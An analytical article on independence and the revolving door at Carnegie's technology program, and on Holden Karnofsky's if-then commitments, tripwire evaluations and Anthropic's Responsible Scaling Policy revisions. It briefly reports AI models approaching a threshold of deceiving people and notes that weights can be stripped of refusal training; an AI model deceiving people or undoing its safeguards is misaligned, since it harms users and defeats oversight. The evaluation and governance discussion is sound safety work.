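Mayorkas, Maurer's former boss, is now a visiting scholar at Carnegie. He is best known for his work on immigration, but he also has a long record in cyber policy. According to Starks (2017) in *Q&A*, he joined the Department of Homeland Security under President Obama to run its citizenship and immigration service and finished as a deputy secretary focused on cybersecurity. He led the department's negotiations with China over a 2015 agreement against stealing intellectual property by hacking. As secretary, he was responsible for 260,000 employees, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Alejandro N. Mayorkas*. There is no published evidence that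 Maurer brought him to Carnegie.

Mayorkas knows how a large department reaches a decision, which few researchers can learn from documents alone. He can also help colleagues reach officials. Like him, the other political appointees who have joined Carnegie's technology work in recent years served Democratic administrations, as did Avril Haines, Carnegie's new president. Their access to government is probably weakest while President Trump is in office.

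Alasdair Phillips-Robins brought more specialized knowledge. He was a senior policy adviser to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo from 2023 to 2025, and the Carnegie Endowment's *Alasdair Phillips-Robins* lists AI, semiconductors and export controls among his subjects there. That experience is a good reason to read what he and Sam Winter-Levy wrote about replacing the AI diffusion rule, but he was also assessing a policy that his own department had issued only four months earlier, in an area he had advised on.

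The AI Frontiers page *Alasdair Phillips-Robins* summarizes his article on selling chips to China. He argued that export rules, which aimed to keep the chips sold to China a generation behind, should instead aim to keep America's total computing power ahead. A buyer can partly make up for weaker chips by buying more of them, so a limit on quality alone may not preserve America's lead. Having worked on the controls as an official, he would have been well placed to see this problem.

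Carnegie listed Phillips-Robins as a former fellow by September 2026. As with Maurer, no public record of his next post has turned up.

The program may have more former officials than these cases suggest. The Carnegie Endowment's staff list includes no earlier careers for the nonresident scholars Nikita Lalwani and Teddy Nemeroff, and only a company post for Bob Kolasky.

Katherine Charlet, the program's first director, went to Google. *Kate Charlet*, a profile from the online safety group FOSI, describes her as the company's director for privacy, safety and security, within its government affairs and public policy team. Her staff's work includes children's policy and government access to data. Google may have valued her decade in government more than her few years at Carnegie.

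When Google hired Caroline Atkinson from the Obama White House to run its policy team, Fortune (2016) observed that a Washington insider could help the company shape policy and ward off investigations. Charlet's job is narrower than Atkinson's was, and much of it requires technical knowledge. But a policy team exists partly to persuade governments, and someone who has worked in government knows which arguments officials find convincing.

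### Tino Cuéllar and Anthropic

The most important move for the program's independence involved Carnegie's president, Tino Cuéllar. On January 21, 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that he had joined its Long-Term Benefit Trust. He remained Carnegie's president until July, so he held both positions for about six months.

The trust selects members of Anthropic's board and advises the company on reducing the risks of AI and spreading its benefits. Trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic. The company chose the first trustees, and since then the sitting trustees have chosen new ones in consultation with it. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) says the design aims for a degree of independence along with a close working relationship. A trustee is therefore supposed to hold the company to its public mission rather than work for it. Before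 Cuéllar's appointment, Anthropic had announced that of another think tank leader, Richard Fontaine, who heads the Center for a New American Security.

Cuéllar left Carnegie for two posts at Stanford, but in August, after about a month, he gave them up to join Anthropic's staff, according to Social Science Space's *Cuéllar Leaving Newly Begun Post at CASBS for Global Policy Role* (2026). Anthropic said he resigned from the trust and became the company's first chief global affairs officer, in charge of policy and government relations worldwide. Holden Karnofsky, a former Carnegie visiting scholar, had already joined the company.

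Anthropic has a direct interest in much of what the program studies. *Anthropic names global affairs chief to tackle AI policy* (Dastin, 2026) noted that the company had endorsed SB 53, the California law that drew on the report Cuéllar co-led. It also reported that the Trump administration had temporarily barred Anthropic from selling its best models to foreigners, an export control of the kind Winter-Levy and Phillips-Robins write about.

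There is no sign in the dates that the trust seat influenced the California report, which came out seven months before he took the seat. SB 53 also imposes duties on Anthropic, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. A skeptic could reply that a large company may welcome mild rules it can easily afford, so the endorsement is weak evidence either way.

The overlap in 2026 is harder to dismiss. Cuéllar had shown with the California report that a president's interests could decide what a researcher in the program worked on. For his last six months as president, he also had a role at one of the companies the program writes about. He also chaired the board of the Hewlett Foundation, which had helped fund the program. None of this shows that he misused these positions, and no evidence has emerged that he altered anyone's findings.

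### How well does the claim of independence hold up?

These moves test the program's claim that Carnegie's long independence helps to "insulate" it from capture by industry and government. Capture means that people who should judge an industry or government come to serve its interests instead.

Critics of the revolving door usually worry that a researcher who may want a job at a company or in the next administration has a reason to criticize it less, even if nobody offers a bribe or asks for leniency. Former officials may also defend decisions they helped make, or share assumptions with old colleagues that an outsider would question. These effects are hard to detect because the evidence would be articles that people chose not to write.

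Carnegie's main answer is its policy on donors. They cannot approve drafts, influence findings or, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Support Carnegie*, choose who takes part in a project. Carnegie refuses money with strings attached and publishes an annual list of donors by size of gift. It allows some donors to stay anonymous, but describes these cases as rare and requires its board to approve them. Carnegie still takes money from the sectors it says it is insulated from. It has a corporate giving program and, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Foundation and Government Giving*, seeks funds from liberal democracies whose interests align with its own.

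The cyber project was particularly close to the institutions it advised. The Carnegie Endowment acknowledged in September 2020 that central banks, finance ministries, SWIFT and other financial firms were supporting the work. A strategy for protecting banks could hardly succeed without them. But the project was also unlikely to conclude that banks should bear far more of the cost themselves, and Carnegie's rules can do little about such a shared outlook.

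Carnegie also takes no institutional positions. Its researchers speak only for themselves, so a donor or a well-connected president has no official line to influence, and colleagues are free to disagree. Scott Singer and Matt Sheehan, for example, differed in their accounts of how Beijing had received the slowdown proposed by Anthropic's chief executive. Sheehan's account, written with Sophie Zhuang and published in November 2026, also reported Chinese distrust of the chief executive's motives, even though Carnegie's former president had joined the company in August. That is some evidence against industry capture. On the government side, Bateman came from the Pentagon but has spent much of his time at Carnegie warning Washington against overreach.

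But a rule against institutional positions leaves much to individual judgment, which critics see as the problem. The donor policy does not cover outside roles such as Cuéllar's or the jobs researchers take after they leave, though Carnegie may have internal conflict-of-interest rules that do. "Insulated" is too strong a word for a program whose people move so freely to and from the institutions they study, even if their published work shows little sign of capture. Carnegie could make the claim easier to check by publishing where its researchers go next, which its biographies of Maurer and Phillips-Robins omit.

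## Holden Karnofsky as a Carnegie visiting scholar, 2024 to 2025

Holden Karnofsky came to Carnegie from philanthropy. He co-founded GiveWell, whose charity recommendations direct hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and then Open Philanthropy, which grew out of a GiveWell project and is now called Coefficient Giving. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Holden Karnofsky*, Open Philanthropy has been one of the largest philanthropic funders of work on AI risk and pandemic preparedness since 2015. Berger (2024), in *Holden Karnofsky is Leaving Open Phil for the Carnegie Endowment*, credited Karnofsky with leading Open Philanthropy to give far more weight to global catastrophes than it had at first.

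Karnofsky left Open Philanthropy on April 29, 2024, and became a Carnegie visiting scholar the same day. He explained that he no longer did much grantmaking, and that it was a problem if people thought he did. He wanted to get away from the power funders have over people who hope for their money. He also thought Open Philanthropy would benefit if his part in its decisions were less ambiguous, especially since he was married to Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic. He kept his seat on its board, at least for the time being.

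At Carnegie he set himself three questions:

- which AI capabilities might raise the risk of a global catastrophe
- how to catch early warning signs of them
- which protections, such as strong information security, developers would need to handle them safely

Karnofsky had already worked on if-then commitments for about a year when he wrote about them at Carnegie. In 2023 he had helped METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, define and promote these company rules under the name "responsible scaling policies".

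His biography and his papers on these commitments disclose the marriage and, through his wife, a financial stake in both Anthropic and OpenAI. The disclosure matters because he was proposing that regulation could be based on a kind of policy that Anthropic had been the first to publish. Readers could take the stake into account, but they could not tell how much to discount his advice.

### His place at Carnegie

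Karnofsky's post was at Carnegie California, not in the technology program, and all four of his Carnegie pieces appeared under the California center's name. His links with the program were informal, and there is no sign that it directed his work. He thanked Jon Bateman for help with drafting and publishing two of the papers. When he announced the move, he listed Matt Sheehan's work on China and Tino Cuéllar's concern about extreme AI risks among Carnegie's attractions. He also wanted to reach foreign policy experts outside his usual network.

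Karnofsky published his first Carnegie piece in September 2024 and three more between December 10 and January 6. The last, *AI Has Been Surprising for Years* (2025), gives the reasoning behind the others. AI used to have stable limits. In 2010 the best system mislabeled 28.2 percent of the images in a standard test, and it took five years for one to beat a skilled human. By 2024, a test of science questions that took experts hours to answer had stayed hard for AI for only months. He argued that if nobody can name a mental task that will stay out of AI's reach, governments have to prepare for dangers they cannot yet observe.

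### How an if-then commitment works

*If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) describes commitments under which a developer must have certain protections in place if a model has a certain dangerous capability, and must delay releasing or developing the model if they are not ready. People who disagree about how soon the danger will come can accept the same commitment, because it requires the protections only once a model has the capability. If that never happens, the developer has to do little more than test for it.

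His main example of a dangerous capability, or "tripwire", is a model's ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. Karnofsky suggested that "substantial" might mean more than 10 percent. He imagined someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months to spare, but no deep expertise. Few people with the skill to make such weapons want to, so a model that supplied the skill could greatly increase the number of people able to make them.

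The developer then has to find out whether its model can do this. In the ideal experiment, some novices would use the model, others would have only ordinary resources, and testers would see who managed to build a weapon. Since nobody can run that experiment, testers could assign harmless laboratory tasks of similar difficulty. They could also have a human expert play the AI, to learn which steps novices find hardest. Most actual tests were much easier, often just questions about biology or chemistry. A model that fails an easy test is probably far from the tripwire, but one that passes isn't necessarily near it. Karnofsky therefore wanted developers to act before a model clearly reached the tripwire.

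Once the tripwire is near, the commitment requires the model to reliably withhold such advice from determined users. The developer can check this by having a "red team" try to trick the model. The developer must also store the model's weights so securely that terrorists would be very unlikely to get them, because anyone who has the weights can undo the model's training to refuse dangerous requests.

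If either protection is missing, the developer must not release the model, or even store it, until the protection is ready. In practice this probably means pausing further development when warning signs appear.

### The six tripwires

Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had already published thresholds of this kind but had explained little about how they chose them. Karnofsky tried to supply some reasoning in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024). He argued that a good tripwire should involve a plausible threat that might come fairly soon and is hard to guard against, since developers can adopt easy protections right away. The potential damage should also be very large, with a real possibility of losses above $100 billion or a substantial likelihood of losses above $10 billion. Fraud might not qualify, though it is a serious harm, because banks could strengthen their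 defenses after the first incidents.

He paired each tripwire with a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that someone could run in practice.

| Area | Tripwire | Hardest practical test |
|---|---|---|
| Basic chemical and biological weapons | Advises a nonexpert as well as a human expert could | Novices attempt safe tasks of similar difficulty |
| Advanced chemical and biological weapons | Lifts moderately funded state programs to the level of a top team in 2023 | People with some expertise attempt safe tasks that normally need top experts |
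| Cyber operations | Brings a moderately funded state program level with the best intelligence services | Cyber experts attack partners who have agreed to it |
| Software flaws | Greatly speeds up the discovery of valuable new flaws | Researchers use the model and track their rate of discovery |
| Persuasion | Greatly increases the number of minds changed per dollar | Trials compare the model with methods such as advertising |
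| AI research | Does the work of a top company's research teams at similar cost, or greatly speeds up AI progress | The model attempts real research tasks, and developers track the pace of progress |

A model that passed a limit eval might still be harmless in the real world, but Karnofsky thought developers should assume the danger was real because no harder test would remain to settle the question. Limit evals also give designers of cheaper tests a goal, which is that failing a cheap test should be good evidence that a model would fail the limit eval.

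The list depends on rough damage estimates. Karnofsky had worked through them with collaborators from other organizations but published no detailed analysis. He thought the case was weaker for the two cyber tripwires than for some of the others. The AI research tripwire covers the widest range of dangers, because a model that sped up AI development could quickly bring on the other five, but the argument for it is the most speculative.

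### Objections and replies

A company can rewrite a promise it makes to itself, as Anthropic did in 2026. Before that rewrite, *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, argued that the company had given a misleading impression, because its policy did not strictly require a pause and the company was unlikely to pause in practice.

Karnofsky conceded much of this in his first paper. He did not expect voluntary promises to stop companies from racing toward large profits, and he wanted governments eventually to regulate developers more strictly than they would regulate themselves. He saw the promises as prototypes that would help companies learn which tests and protections worked. Regulators could then enforce those tests and protections, perhaps starting in about two years.

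In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency as AI Products*, Karnofsky (2024) defended companies' revision of their AI safety policies as a strength. Nuclear regulators can put numbers on a limited set of known accidents, but many of the worst AI risks involve systems that do not exist yet, so equally rigorous rules could take decades to develop. He wanted companies to treat safety policies like early versions of software, releasing them quickly and then fixing their faults. He suggested that critics look less at whether a policy is rigorous and more at how often companies improve it. This is a good answer to the criticism that the policies are vague, but a weaker answer to the criticism that companies rewrite them, because a company that can revise its policy to fix a bad test can also drop a burdensome promise.

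Tests can also miss a capability. A model may do badly because the testers wrote poor prompts or didn't give it the right tools, and further training may bring out skills it didn't show before. Karnofsky proposed giving skilled testers enough time to get the best performance they could from a model, and leaving a safety margin. He accepted that no test would fully rule out a dangerous capability.

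Anthropic's experience has supported his caution. Anthropic (2026) reports on its policy updates page that some of its early tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, though it thought the resulting risk was low. In February 2026 the company decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It admitted that crossing the threshold was becoming harder to rule out with confidence, and that the judgment was more subjective than it would like.

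Karnofsky also admitted that thresholds are hard to choose in advance and that the worst dangers may turn out to be ones nobody has thought of. He argued that a threshold aimed at the wrong danger can still be useful, because many threats call for the same protections. Better security for model weights, for example, helps against almost any misuse of a stolen model.

*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, another LessWrong post, argues that companies should act as if they had promised in 2020 to pause once AI appeared to deceive people. Someone writing a commitment then might have made that promise, and models have since met or nearly met the condition. People in 2020 may have chosen the threshold badly, and later evidence can be a good reason to move it. But a company under commercial pressure will find such reasons easily, so it matters who has the power to move the threshold.

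If careful developers stop while careless ones continue, the careless ones may take the lead. To address this risk, Karnofsky suggested that early commitments could include an "escape clause" allowing a company to abandon its promise if a rival that had made no such promise was close to building a more capable model. In 2024 he hoped this situation was not imminent.

### Anthropic and the retreat from firm promises

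Karnofsky joined Anthropic in January 2025. No announcement of the move by Anthropic or Carnegie has turned up, and his Carnegie Endowment biography says only that he is no longer with Carnegie California. His later public writing about Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's version of an if-then commitment, makes his new role clear.

On March 31, 2025, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately funded state programs develop weapons. This threshold closely resembles Karnofsky's second tripwire, and he may have brought the idea to Anthropic. But he had developed his tripwires partly in conversation with AI companies, so they could have influenced him instead.

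That spring, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) was still a firm public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. On February 24, 2026, the company replaced it with version 3.0. Karnofsky led the new version's development, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI. Anthropic's main reason for the change was the competition problem he had described at Carnegie. The analysis also reports a second reason, that the old policy gave the company an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could trigger expensive protections or a pause.

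Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July 8, keeps the conditions of an if-then commitment but loosens the required responses. It still lists dangerous capabilities, including help with chemical and biological weapons and the automation of AI research. For each one, Anthropic now separates what it plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It says it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide measures alone, but promises to stay in line with them when it can be confident that its main competitors are doing the same.

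The company already has protections in place for basic weapons advice, the subject of Karnofsky's example, and promises to keep them at least as strong. The gap between what it recommends for the industry and what it plans to do itself is widest for automated AI research, where protection is hardest to achieve. It recommends that the industry secure models even against the strongest states, but its own plan is to complete ambitious security research projects.

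Anthropic now relies more on openness. It publishes safety goals, grades its own progress, and issues risk reports, some of which outsiders review. Since April 2026, its Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request these reviews, and the reviewers have needed its approval. Cuéllar was on the Trust when these rules took effect.

The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the rewrite broke promises on which many people had based important decisions. On the day of the release, Karnofsky (2026) had predicted in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that moving away from firm commitments would upset some people. He wrote that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had specifically warned that it might drop key commitments if rivals did not adopt similar ones. He accepted that people could easily have thought the company was binding itself to pause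 even if its rivals did not, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. One reader wrote that Anthropic employees, though not Karnofsky, had encouraged the impression more than a dozen times.

Another reader thought that his first Carnegie paper contradicted his new position. Karnofsky answered that his writing on if-then commitments had always relied on government action to make them work, and had generally discussed escape clauses. The paper supports both claims. But its definition of a commitment includes a plain promise to delay, and it mentions only much later that a commitment "can" contain an escape clause, so it was reasonable for a reader to take the definition at face value.

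He also wrote that political support for slowing AI when safety required it was much weaker than he had hoped, and that some of the original aims of these policies now looked untenable. Some critics replied that Anthropic could do more to create that support. One pointed to the money he stood to gain through his wife when the company went public.

Regulation has not gone as far as Karnofsky hoped. In December 2024 he suggested laws that would make companies publish their safety practices but let them decide the details. California's SB 53, which drew on Scott Singer's report, is close to that. It is still far from having a government set the tripwires and stop a company that crosses one unprepared.

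The promises still seem to affect what Anthropic does. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written Swedish summary of a Financial Times report, says the company activated part of its policy in November. Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) says that on November 30 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. This pause is narrower than the one in Karnofsky's example, which could extend to development. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which announced the pause, also proposed legislation to let the government block risky training. That would give such promises the outside enforcement Karnofsky had said they would eventually need.
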